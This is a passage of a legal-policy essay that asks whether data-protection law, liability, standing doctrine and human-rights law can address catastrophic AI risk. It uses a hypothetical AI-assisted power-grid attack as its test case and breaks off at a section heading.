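# Individual-harm regulation and catastrophic risk from advanced AI

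## Individual harm, catastrophic harm and the kinds of rule that address them

Individual-harm regulation is law that protects identifiable people. It includes data-protection law, anti-discrimination law and most accident law, which give a particular person a right and a remedy against whoever infringes it. Much of the law that now applies to artificial intelligence is of this kind. For example, a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring program can complain of discrimination, and a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic device can sue for compensation.

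Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass death or very large economic loss (American state laws on the most advanced AI put figures on both). With AI, the concern is mainly the most capable general-purpose models, which other companies build into their own products. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that five to ten American firms develop such systems, and count large-scale cyberattacks and help with biological weapons among the dangers. Such a catastrophe may never happen, but if it does, it will hurt a great many people at once. Nobody will have been hurt before then, so a law that depends on an injured person coming forward can't be used until it is too late to prevent the harm. Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about whether such law can be extended to cover this risk, whether a different kind of rule is necessary, or whether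 AI needs any special rule at all.

### Three kinds of harm

*Beyond the individual*, by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021), distinguishes three kinds of harm that AI can cause, based on whose interests are harmed. Harm here means a wrongful setback to an interest, including the breach of a right even where nobody suffers physically.

Smuha's main example is a facial recognition system that works worse on people of colour. If the police stop a man because the system has confused him with a suspect, he suffers individual harm, which is harm to an identifiable person. Many others of the same skin colour may suffer the same wrong, and the sum of these individual harms is a collective harm, even if the victims don't know one another. Societal harm is damage to the interest that everyone has, including people the system never scans, in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.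 Adding up the individual cases does not capture it. The distinction is even clearer in election manipulation. A campaign that uses AI to profile and mislead voters wrongs those voters, but the integrity of the election also matters to people the campaign never reached.

The societal harms Smuha describes tend to build up slowly, through a practice that many organisations repeat, and often show only years later. National Board of Trade Sweden's *Collective Societal Risks* raises a similar concern. It describes EU regulation as centred on individual harm, identifiable incidents and clear causality, and argues that such regulation therefore misses the gradual effects of lawful ranking and recommendation systems on markets and behaviour. A catastrophe, by contrast, is sudden and obvious.

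### A power-grid attack

A hypothetical case helps show where catastrophic harm belongs. An unknown attacker uses a general-purpose AI model to shut down a regional power grid for a week. Two hundred people die, and losses reach $30 billion. In a near-miss version, defenders stop the attack in time and nobody is harmed.

A recent disaster suggests that the invented case is of a plausible size. In February 2021 a winter storm caused blackouts across most of Texas for four days. *Winter Storm Uri 2021* (Donald, 2021) cites a survey in which 69 percent of Texans had lost power at some point that week. The Texas Comptroller (2021) estimated the financial losses at $80 billion to $130 billion, and the Texas Tribune (2022) reported a final official toll of 246 deaths. Those totals cover the whole storm, including burst pipes and icy roads, so they are only a rough guide to what a week without electricity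 would do on its own.

It is less certain whether an attacker could use AI to cause it. In August 2026, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) described a wave of attacks on utilities. American officials had warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script in attacks on water systems, and Iran-backed hackers had reportedly forced a British power plant to close for four days. The damage was limited. Some American towns told residents to boil their water, but the British closure did not affect the wider power supply, and the reports did not connect AI with that attack. By October, a security company had tested ten models on planning attacks against industrial systems, and three of them succeeded in roughly 90 percent of attempts (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*). Those tests measured planning, not the ability to carry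 out an attack on a working grid.

After the attack, most of the damage is collective harm in Smuha's sense. Two hundred families have each lost someone, thousands of businesses have each lost money, and the total is the sum of those losses. Some of the harm is societal, because people in other regions also have an interest in a power supply that attackers cannot switch off. But nearly everything that makes the event terrible happened to particular people or businesses, and a court could in principle hear from each of them.

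Before the attack, none of those people can be identified. No resident can show that the attack will happen or that it will strike their region rather than another, and in any given year the most likely outcome is that nobody dies. *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones* calls the lives at stake in such low-probability events unpredictable statistical lives. Lives are predictable in the statistical sense when the number of deaths can be estimated in advance, as when a road authority knows fairly accurately how many drivers will die next year, though not which ones. The paper argues that decision-makers usually take less care to protect unpredictable lives, even when the number at stake is the same. One reason is that low probabilities are hard to estimate.

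Suppose that the grid attack has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year. Its expected toll is then 0.2 deaths and $30 million a year. A defective heater that kills one person every five years has the same expected toll in lives. But each death from the heater leaves a family who can sue, and judges and insurers can learn from the growing record. The grid attack would most probably produce no lawsuits or record for centuries, and then kill two hundred people in a week. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt 2024) cites the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence of the harm done by overlooking such events.

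So catastrophic harm differs from societal harm in more than scale, although the two often appear together in arguments for new AI law. Both lack a suitable claimant while prevention is still possible. Smuha found a model for addressing this problem in environmental law, where officials must assess a project's effects in advance and members of the public can challenge a decision without proving that it injured them.

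### Rules before harm and liability after harm

The law can reduce a danger in two ways. Rules before harm, which lawyers call *ex ante* regulation, impose duties that apply whether or not anyone has been harmed, such as testing a product, obtaining a licence or reporting an incident. Liability after harm, or *ex post* liability, is a duty to pay compensation once someone has been harmed. Liability also helps prevent harm indirectly, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them.

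Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, describes the law then emerging for AI as mostly risk regulation. An expert agency usually oversees such rules, which aim to lower risk across a population, whereas liability compensates individuals for harm they have already suffered. Kaminski argues that liability is hard to apply to AI because the harms tend to occur at scale, their causes are hard to trace, and some are still only risks of future injury. Kaminski also has reservations about risk regulation, because it normally presumes that the technology will go ahead and needs only adjustment, and because the AI versions have been light-touch and rely heavily on companies assessing themselves.

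In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) named four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk, whether a company could pay in full for the harm it did, whether it might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), turned the first three into a small mathematical model.

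Let *x* be the amount a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the cost of the harm if the accident happens. The best outcome for society is the level of care that minimises

*x + p(x) · h*,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that faces only liability does a different sum. It pays only if someone sues, which happens with probability *q*, and it cannot pay more than its assets, *y*. It therefore minimises

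*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*.

If a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay the damages, the two sums are equal and liability alone leads the company to take the right amount of care. Otherwise, the company takes too little care.

In the grid attack, *h* is $30 billion, excluding the deaths. A developer (the company that trained the model) with $10 billion in assets and a one in four chance of being sued would take precautions suited to a $2.5 billion accident, a twelfth of the real one. Even a developer that could pay the whole $30 billion would, with the same chance of a suit, act as if the accident cost $7.5 billion. Shavell thought lawsuits least likely where harm is widely dispersed or hard to trace to its source, as when an unknown attacker may have used any of several models.

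Rules that apply before harm occurs avoid this weakness, because a company must meet the standard regardless of its assets or how unlikely a lawsuit is. But in the model, the regulator cannot tell how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard suited to the average company. Safer companies then spend too much on care, and more dangerous ones spend too little.

That is why Shavell generally favoured using both. The standard guarantees a minimum, the prospect of damages leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it, and the regulator can set the standard lower than it otherwise would. But if *q* or *y* is low enough, liability no longer leads any company to do more than the standard requires, so adding it achieves nothing. This exception matters a good deal for catastrophes. Whether it applies to AI catastrophes depends on facts about tracing, insurance and company wealth, and much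 of the disagreement about AI liability is about those facts.

Both methods have difficulty with the question of who knows more about the risks. Shavell's basic model assumes that companies understand the harm they could do, and an extension shows that rules can help where companies underestimate a danger that the regulator sees. In AI, developers seem to have most of the knowledge, and Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the American government as short of technical expertise. They do not conclude that it should wait. They think the main task of regulation for now is to find out how large the risks are, which is a reason to require disclosure early and a reason against detailed technical standards.

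In the near-miss version, the same model and the same attacker come close to causing a disaster, but no one dies and there is no blackout. Liability does not apply because there is nothing to compensate. A duty to test the model or report the incident can apply in both versions.

### What a rule can attach to

A legal duty also needs an object, something whose presence brings the duty into force. For AI there are four main candidates.

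Data-protection law regulates the use of personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation needs a legal basis, such as consent, before it handles a person's data, and that person can ask the organisation to show, correct or erase the data. Some lawmakers have wanted to regulate uses of AI more broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required written risk plans from businesses whose AI systems affected people's access to jobs, loans or health care. The grid attacker need not use anyone's personal data, and would be unlikely to comply with a requirement to write a risk plan.

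Other rules apply to products. American drug regulation, for example, applies primarily to each medicine rather than to the firm that makes it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this works because drug development changes slowly and because what a drugmaker does after shipping a pill does not usually make that pill more dangerous.

A rule can attach to a model instead. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model partly by whether developers can integrate it into "a variety of downstream systems or applications" (Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reproduce part of the definition). The same model may be used in a customer-service assistant, a programming tool and the grid attack. The Act adds duties for models with systemic risk, a term that it ties to the most advanced capabilities. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticises that link as a conceptual error. The argument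 for starting with the model is that dangerous properties arise in training, where users can neither see nor remove them. However, a model's danger also depends on the software around it and on the computing power available when it runs.

Finally, a rule can apply to a company, as much of American banking and insurance regulation does. A bank's products can turn risky overnight if its internal processes fail, and Ball and Ramakrishnan believe AI developers are more like banks than drug makers in this respect. A developer might let a rival state steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, and a rule about the properties of one model would not address either failure. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

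These categories can overlap because a law can regulate something other than the feature that triggers it. A statute could use model size to decide which companies it covers, then impose duties on everything those companies do.

Five positions on catastrophic AI risk follow from different choices among these methods and objects:

- Extend rights law: courts and regulators should read existing data-protection and human-rights law broadly enough to reach large-scale dangers, as Dutch judges did for climate change in the *Urgenda* case of 2019.
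- Regulate uses and build resilience: the organisations that put AI to work should manage its risks in context, as an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends, while governments strengthen the grids and emergency services on which lives depend.
- Regulate models: the company that supplies a highly capable model should have to assess and reduce its risks before anyone misuses it.
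- Rely on liability: those responsible should pay for the harm, if necessary under the strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) and pooled compensation that *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) draws from nuclear power and other hazardous fields.
- Trigger duties by compute: special duties should begin once the training of a model has taken more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations, on the theory that more computation tends to produce more dangerous abilities.

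## Why rules on personal data, consent and individual claims miss catastrophic risk

European data-protection law applies before anyone is harmed, which is unusual for law that protects individuals. Poscher (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Right to Data Protection*, contrasts it with other fundamental rights. Citizens normally cannot sue merely because police habits make it more likely that officers will some day break up a demonstration. But a state that wants to collect data on its citizens' political or religious beliefs must justify doing so at once, even when nobody has misused the data or plans to. The GDPR works the same way for companies.

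This makes the GDPR a better tool for prevention than ordinary accident law. The argument that it still misses catastrophic risk is mostly that its rules address dangers from using personal data, which the grid attack need not involve. The argument has six steps, in the order a lawyer would take them, from whether the GDPR applies at all to what a regulator could do about a breach. The law might prevent an attack at any of these steps, so the argument holds only if the law falls short at all six.

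### Whether the GDPR applies

The GDPR applies only to the processing of personal data (Article 2), which Article 4 defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. The Court of Justice of the EU reads this definition broadly. In *Breyer* (2016), it held that a visitor's temporary IP address was personal data for a website operator that could not itself name the visitor. It was enough that German law gave the operator a way to get the name through the internet provider, for instance after a cyberattack. *AI Meets the GDPR* (2025) notes that the GDPR has been nicknamed the "law of everything" because the definition is so broad.

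Training a large language model on text from the web normally involves personal data, but regulators disagree about whether the finished model contains any. In a July 2024 paper, the Hamburg data-protection authority argued that it does not, because the numbers inside a trained model do not correspond in any meaningful way to information about identifiable people (described in G'sell, *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, 2025). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national authorities sit, took a different view that December. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) requires authorities to judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data by querying it. This must hold for every person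 in the training data and for every method that anyone is reasonably likely to try.

Many of the most capable models would probably fail this test, since researchers have extracted training data from some large models. The scope rule therefore does not exempt most advanced models in practice, but it is unrelated to how dangerous a model is. A customer-service model that has memorised a few telephone numbers falls under the GDPR, while a model that is good at attacking industrial control systems might not, if its developer had removed the personal data from the training set. The opinion also deals with a developer that breaks the law in training and then makes the model anonymous, which would not reduce the model's ability to disable a power grid. As long as running the model involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR would not apply to its operation and that the earlier breach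 should not affect it.

If the developer in the grid case offers its model in the EU, the GDPR probably applies, but only because the training data contains names. The GDPR also protects the attacker, whose account details and conversations are personal data, so the developer needs a legal basis to scan conversations for signs of an attack. That basis should not be hard to find, because the EDPB gives improving threat detection in an information system as an example of an interest that can justify processing. The GDPR allows the monitoring that might stop the attack but does not require it. The same analysis applies to the near miss, because nothing in Articles 2 and 4 depends on whether anyone was hurt.

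### Consent cannot cover other people

Consent is the best-known legal basis for using personal data, but the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove doubted that it could achieve what lawmakers expected. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he argued that people rarely read or understand privacy notices, and that even well-informed people cannot manage their relations with hundreds of organisations one at a time. Harm also often comes from combining pieces of data that each seemed harmless when people gave them away. To rely on consent for training on web text, developers would have to ask millions of people and, as G'sell points out, name a specific purpose for a model whose later uses nobody can predict.

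Even if all of these problems with obtaining consent were solved, consent would not address the risk to the grid, because the people at risk are not the ones giving it. A user can accept the risk that a chatbot will leak their own messages, but can't accept on behalf of two hundred strangers the risk that the same model will help someone cut off the power. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities, and an agreement between a company and its customers doesn't reflect them.

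In *Data Pollution* (2019), the legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar compares personal data to the carbon fuel of the old economy. Privacy law treats the damage as a private matter between a company and the people whose data it holds, but Ben-Shahar argues that the information some people give away also harms others and degrades public goods. Ben-Shahar expects contracts and disclosure duties to do as little about these harms as they did about factory smoke, and proposes tools from environmental law instead, including limits on production, a tax on data, and liability for data spills.

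Salomé Viljoen points out in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that companies collect data about one person mostly to learn about others like them. If some drivers let an insurer track them, for example, the insurer can draw conclusions about similar drivers who refused. Viljoen calls the link between a person and the data collector vertical, and the links among people who share relevant features horizontal. Law built on individual control deals only with the vertical link.

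The grid attack fits the general argument about externalities better than it fits either theory. The harm comes from what the model can do, not from what one customer's data revealed about another. A tax on personal data, or democratic control over its use, would do little about a model that learned its skills from code and engineering manuals.

The GDPR also lets a developer process personal data without consent by relying on its "legitimate interests". As the EDPB describes the test, the company must weigh the interests of the people whose data it uses (data subjects) against its own interests or those of a third party. A third party's benefit from the processing therefore counts in the company's favour, but the risk that the resulting model will kill a third party does not, as such, count against it, whether an attack succeeds or narrowly fails.

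### What access, erasure and objection can change

The GDPR's rights to see and erase one's data, and to object to its use (Articles 15, 17 and 21), are hard to apply to a trained model. G'sell explains that a developer that wants to remove one person's data would have to discard the model and train a new one, or try "machine unlearning", techniques for removing the influence of chosen data, which may not satisfy the GDPR. When someone complained that ChatGPT kept getting their date of birth wrong, OpenAI answered that the only effective remedy would be to block all personal data about the complainant, and that doing this for a public figure would unjustifiably restrict freedom of expression.

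Even if unlearning worked perfectly and every resident of the region demanded erasure, the model would lose only its information about them. It would retain what it learned from other material about how control systems work and how to find weaknesses in them. One person's data also has very little effect on a large model. *How to handle GDPR data access requests in AI-driven personal data processing*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, calls the effect of a person's name on a large language model negligible. It concludes that people should not use their GDPR rights to have a model deleted or retrained unless there are signs that the model generates or leaks personal data.

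After the near miss, an engineer at the grid company could ask the developer for a copy of any data it holds about them. The copy might include an old email address, but it would not show how the attacker used the model or what else the model can do.

### How far an impact assessment could reach

Article 35 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) comes closest to a rule about dangerous technology. Before a company starts processing that is likely to pose a high risk to "the rights and freedoms of natural persons", it must carry out a data protection impact assessment. If the assessment shows that the risk would be high without measures to reduce it, Article 36 requires the company to consult the data-protection authority. The authority has eight weeks to respond, plus six more in complex cases, and can use its enforcement powers as well as give advice. If "rights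 and freedoms" includes the right to life of anyone a model might harm, the EU has had a kind of safety review for advanced AI since the GDPR took effect in 2018.

The wording partly supports that reading. "Natural persons" is a wider term than "data subjects", and the company's safeguards must take account of data subjects "and other persons concerned". The EDPB has acknowledged that AI models can endanger people's safety when someone uses them maliciously. It suggests that authorities consider whether a developer has put controls on harmful uses, such as phishing and disinformation. Many of the two hundred people who die in the grid attack are also probably data subjects in the ordinary sense, because training a model on much of the public web involves processing data about them.

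The rest of Article 35 supports a narrower reading. The company must assess the impact "on the protection of personal data", and the assessment must cover risks to data subjects. The EDPB's remarks about misuse concern the legitimate-interests test, which also weighs only data subjects' interests against the company's. Most importantly, the risk has to result from the processing. Poscher cites a case from Solove's catalogue of privacy harms in which public authorities gave a stalker his victim's address, which he used to find and kill her. The personal data made that killing possible. In the grid case, the attack would go ahead as before even if the developer removed every resident's data from the model.

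Assessing risk one person at a time can also make a catastrophic risk look small. Suppose that ten million people live in the region and the yearly chance of an attack is still one in a thousand. Each resident's chance of dying in an attack is then one in 50 million a year, which an assessor who considers each data subject separately will not find high. Poscher argues that the law should tolerate small digital risks, just as courts do not order a city to cut down healthy park trees because one might fall on someone in a storm. Judged only by the risk to each resident, the grid attack would seem just as tolerable.

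A company must also make its assessment before the processing begins, which for training means before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. But Article 35 also requires a review when the risk changes. On the broad reading, the near miss would be such a change, and the developer would have to review its safeguards against misuse. On the narrow reading, it would have to do so only if the incident revealed a new danger to personal data. The broad reading is plausible on when a company must carry out an assessment, but weak on what the assessment must contain.

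### Who can sue

Anyone who suffers damage because of an infringement of the GDPR has a right to compensation under Article 82. In the leading case, *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21, 2023), Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings. It classed one resident as likely to favour a particular party but did not pass the information on. The resident sued for €1,000 for upset and loss of confidence. The Court of Justice held that a claimant must show damage caused by the infringement, but that the damage need not reach any threshold of seriousness.

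The Court later held, in a case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency (C-340/21, 2023), that people could in principle claim compensation for the fear that criminals would misuse their stolen data. The following month, in *MediaMarktSaturn* (C-687/21, 2024), it ruled out compensation for a purely hypothetical risk of misuse. Residents who fear that an AI model may one day help attackers cut off their power would struggle to claim under either judgment, because their fear isn't about their data and nobody can show that the attack will happen.

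A family bereaved by an attack has certainly suffered damage, and "any person" in Article 82 of the GDPR seems wide enough to include people who are not data subjects. But the family would have to show that a breach of the GDPR caused the death. Unlawful scraping of names would not qualify, because the attacker did not need the names.

American federal courts have a similar requirement but apply it at the start of a case. Under the doctrine of standing, a court will not hear a plaintiff who has no concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Supreme Court let those people sue for damages over the company's careless matching but, by five votes to four, turned away the other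 6,332, whose misleading files had not been sent to anyone outside the company. The majority held that a risk of future harm, if sufficiently imminent and substantial, can support a request for an injunction but not, by itself, a claim for damages.

Courts have sometimes accepted a small probability of harm as grounds to sue. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-depleting pesticide, although each member's lifetime risk of skin cancer from it was only about one in 200,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so the court inferred that two to four of them would fall ill. However, the group was not seeking damages, and the case came fifteen years before *TransUnion*.

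Even so, the same reasoning would be hard to apply to the grid. Half a million of the region's residents could form a group of the same size. Over seventy years, there is a 93 percent chance that no attack happens and none of them dies, and a 7 percent chance of at least one attack, which would kill about ten of them. A court therefore could not infer that any member will be a victim. Decision-makers tend to neglect unpredictable statistical lives like these, and standing doctrine makes that neglect a legal rule.

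After the near miss, the residents have no claim in America or Europe, though the grid company may be able to recover what it spent on repelling the attack. If the attack succeeds, standing is not a problem in America because the families and businesses have concrete injuries. The dispute is then over whether the developer is liable for those injuries under product liability or negligence law.

### What a data-protection authority can do

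A data protection authority can act without an injured claimant, and few developers could ignore its powers. Article 58 of the GDPR allows it to investigate a company, order changes and ban processing. Article 83 allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

However, much of a data protection authority's work consists of disputes between individuals and the organisations that hold their data. According to *How to handle GDPR data access requests in AI-driven personal data processing*, requests for access were the largest source of complaints in 2022 in both Britain (37 percent) and Ireland (42 percent). Judging whether a model can plan an attack on a control system takes different skills from resolving such complaints. National authorities also differ in how they apply the GDPR to AI, and G’sell notes that strict measures such as Italy's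 restrictions on chatbots apply only within the country that adopts them. The EU's newer AI Act gives its central regulator a panel of independent experts to advise on systemic risks from general-purpose models, although G’sell is unsure how well that will work.

More staff and better coordination could reduce these problems, but authorities could still punish only infringements of the GDPR. If an authority banned the attacker's model because the developer had scraped names unlawfully, the developer could retrain the model without the names and put it back on the market with the same ability to attack a grid.

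An authority might not hear of the near miss. Article 33 of the GDPR requires an organisation to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The grid company would have to report a breach of its customer records, but the GDPR would not require it to report an intrusion that reached only the control system, although separate cybersecurity rules might. The model's developer would have to report under Article 33 only if the attack also exposed personal data that the developer held.

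### Which gaps an amendment could close

Some of these gaps are in the law itself and would remain even if every authority had unlimited staff. Governments could close the others by enforcing existing law better.

| Step | Where the gap lies | What an amendment could do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Text | Cover models with dangerous capabilities, whether or not they contain personal data |
| Consent | Text | Very little, because no form of consent binds outsiders |
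| Individual rights | Text; also enforcement, because erasure from a model is technically hard | Make erasure more effective, with no effect on dangerous capabilities |
| Impact assessment | Text, though a broad reading is possible | Require companies to assess severe risks to anyone, not only to data subjects |
| Claims | Text in the EU; the Constitution in American federal courts | In the EU, let associations seek preventive orders without proof of damage |
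| Regulators | Enforcement (expertise, uneven practice) and text (remedies) | Allow orders aimed at dangerous capabilities; expertise needs money instead |

The scope of the GDPR would be the hardest to change because the EU adopted it under Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows rules on the processing of personal data. A rule for models that contain no such data would need another legal basis, such as the power to regulate the internal market, which the EU also used for the AI Act. Such a rule would in effect be a general AI safety law, even if lawmakers put it in the GDPR. A more modest amendment to Article 35 could require developers already covered by the GDPR to assess the danger to everyone. That would include most large models for as long as developers train them on personal data.

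In the United States, Congress can create new legal rights, but under *TransUnion* it cannot let people sue in federal court without a concrete injury. It could instead have a public agency enforce those rights. State courts follow their own rules on standing.

The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 and which is now before the EU institutions, would change several digital laws at once to reduce costs for business. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the main changes to the GDPR. Information would no longer be personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person it relates to. A new article would confirm that companies can develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, and an exception would allow leftover sensitive data in training sets. Organisations would have to report a data breach to the authority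 only if it was likely to pose a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so.

The member states agreed their own version on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they rejected the new definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymisation, which makes data harder to link to a person. Under an earlier draft, a developer that could remove sensitive data only by re-engineering its model would have to protect that data against further use, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

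Accounts of the October text differ on how much freedom it gives developers. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that companies could train AI on personal data if this served their legitimate interests, and that people would keep a right to object. The privacy campaign group noyb reads the text more harshly in *AI* (2026), arguing that almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically become lawful and that the text's safeguards merely repeat existing duties.

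None of this is law yet. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the member states can begin only after that. The Parliament has many amendments to consider, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) covers more than 1,000 on the GDPR and online tracking.

The proposals would make little difference to the grid attack, and mostly for the worse. A firmer legal basis for training would leave authorities with fewer grounds for stopping a large model, although danger to outsiders was never clearly one of them. If the Commission's higher threshold for reporting breaches were adopted, authorities would also hear about fewer near misses.

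## The case for relying on rights and data-protection law

A supporter of rights law could accept these criticisms of the GDPR's wording and still prefer it to a new regime. Data-protection authorities already have staff and legal powers, and they have stopped AI products within days. Human-rights judges have ordered a government to act on harm that is partly in the future. And if disasters result from smaller wrongs, a law that prevents those wrongs should also make disasters less likely.

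### What data-protection authorities have achieved

On March 20, 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers. Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. It suspended the ban in April, subject to nine conditions (Chiara, 2025, *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*). Among other things, OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data in training, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT. It also had to change its legal basis for training and keep out young children.

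According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check within weeks. The Garante did not need a court order.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026, because the Garante no longer had authority over the case. Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the authority of the country where it has its main establishment. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had formally taken on that role for OpenAI in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then, but the judge held that any case without a final decision should have moved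 to Ireland.

The court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) points out that this is now, at least in principle, for the Irish authority to decide. The Cross-Border Data Forum, writing before the court gave its reasons, thought the Garante might appeal.

A supporter of data-protection law would say that the ban mattered more than the fine, and could point to similar results in Ireland. In June 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The pause lasted almost a year, and Meta added safeguards before it went ahead. In August 2024 the authority went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

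Much of this work happens before a product is launched. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes a voluntary process in which officials comment on a product's design before the company processes any data. The Commission (2026) reports that it engaged with companies on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025.

The authority's most recent success concerns AI agents that can read a user's email and private messages. Several companies had planned to train models on what their agents found there. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on December 4, announced that the companies had agreed not to. One of the authority's objections was that people who write to someone with such an agent probably do not know about it. So data-protection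 law can protect outsiders who never consented, although it protects only their data.

Formal enforcement is much weaker. According to official figures cited by PPC Land, only 1.3 percent of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The Garante still fines AI companies. In July 2026, it fined the operator of the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000, partly for completing its data protection impact assessment late, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported. A fine that small would not worry a leading developer, and voluntary talks work only while companies believe that harsher action may follow.

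### Orders to delete models

American regulators have a more drastic remedy, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has required companies to delete improperly obtained data and destroy the models they built with it. As with other ill-gotten gains, the aim is to stop a company from profiting from its misconduct, which it could still do if it deleted the data but kept the model.

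The standard example is the photo-storage company Everalbum. The FTC alleged that Everalbum misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their pictures and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, the company had to delete the photos and any facial recognition models it developed with them. In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose Kurbo app had collected children's data without proper parental consent. A 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also required the deletion of models built from customers' images.

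European authorities may have a similar power. The EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models mentions erasing the model itself as a possible corrective measure, if the circumstances justify it.

These orders partly answer the objection that a developer could retrain its model on lawful data and sell it again. Retraining a leading model would take months and cost a great deal of money, so the threat of deletion gives a developer a strong reason to obtain its data lawfully. But the American orders were settlements, and none involved a leading general-purpose model. Deletion also works only while the developer controls every copy, so an order to the developer cannot recall a model it has already published for anyone to download.

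### Human rights and future harm

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 governments rather than companies, but a government can breach it by failing to control what others do. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip that buried nearby homes and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years before the explosion. The European Court of Human Rights held that the right to life requires states to regulate any activity, public or private, that may put lives at risk.

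In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the Court applied similar duties to a danger that affects a whole population and will worsen over decades. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, along with four women individually, complained that their government was doing too little about climate change, which exposes elderly people to deadlier heatwaves.

The Court refused to treat the four women as victims. To qualify, each would have had to show that climate change exposed her to especially intense harm and that she had a pressing need for individual protection. The judges set this threshold very high because climate change affects almost everyone, and they did not want to let just anyone challenge a government's policy.

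The Court allowed the association to sue on behalf of people threatened by climate change without showing that any of its members would qualify as a victim. The association only had to be lawfully established, dedicated to defending people's rights against that threat, and genuinely representative of those affected. By 16 votes to one, the Court held that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life because it had not set a carbon budget or an equivalent limit on its emissions and had missed its earlier targets. It was enough that reasonable measures would have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, even without proof that they would have prevented it.

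The ruling on the four women suggests that a court would turn away someone who bears only a small share of an AI risk that everyone faces. The ruling on the association suggests that a group formed to protect people from dangerous AI could bring a case instead. It could argue that a government with no rules for the most capable models is like Switzerland without a carbon budget. Smuha warned in 2021 that human-rights cases about problems of this kind usually still require proof of individual harm. *KlimaSeniorinnen* removed much of that obstacle for associations, at least on climate change.

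The *KlimaSeniorinnen* judgment may not help claimants outside climate cases. The judges relied on broad scientific agreement about a danger that was already causing deaths, and on targets that governments had accepted. AI has no equivalent of a carbon budget, and experts disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe. In *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), a case about toxic waste dumped and burned near Naples, the European Court of Human Rights refused to let associations sue on behalf of their members, because it regarded the *KlimaSeniorinnen* rule allowing such suits as specific to climate change. But it held that Italy had violated the right to life of residents who could not prove that the pollution had made them ill.

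Governments can also resist such judgments. In June 2024 both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that Switzerland was already doing enough about climate change.

### Collective actions and environmental law

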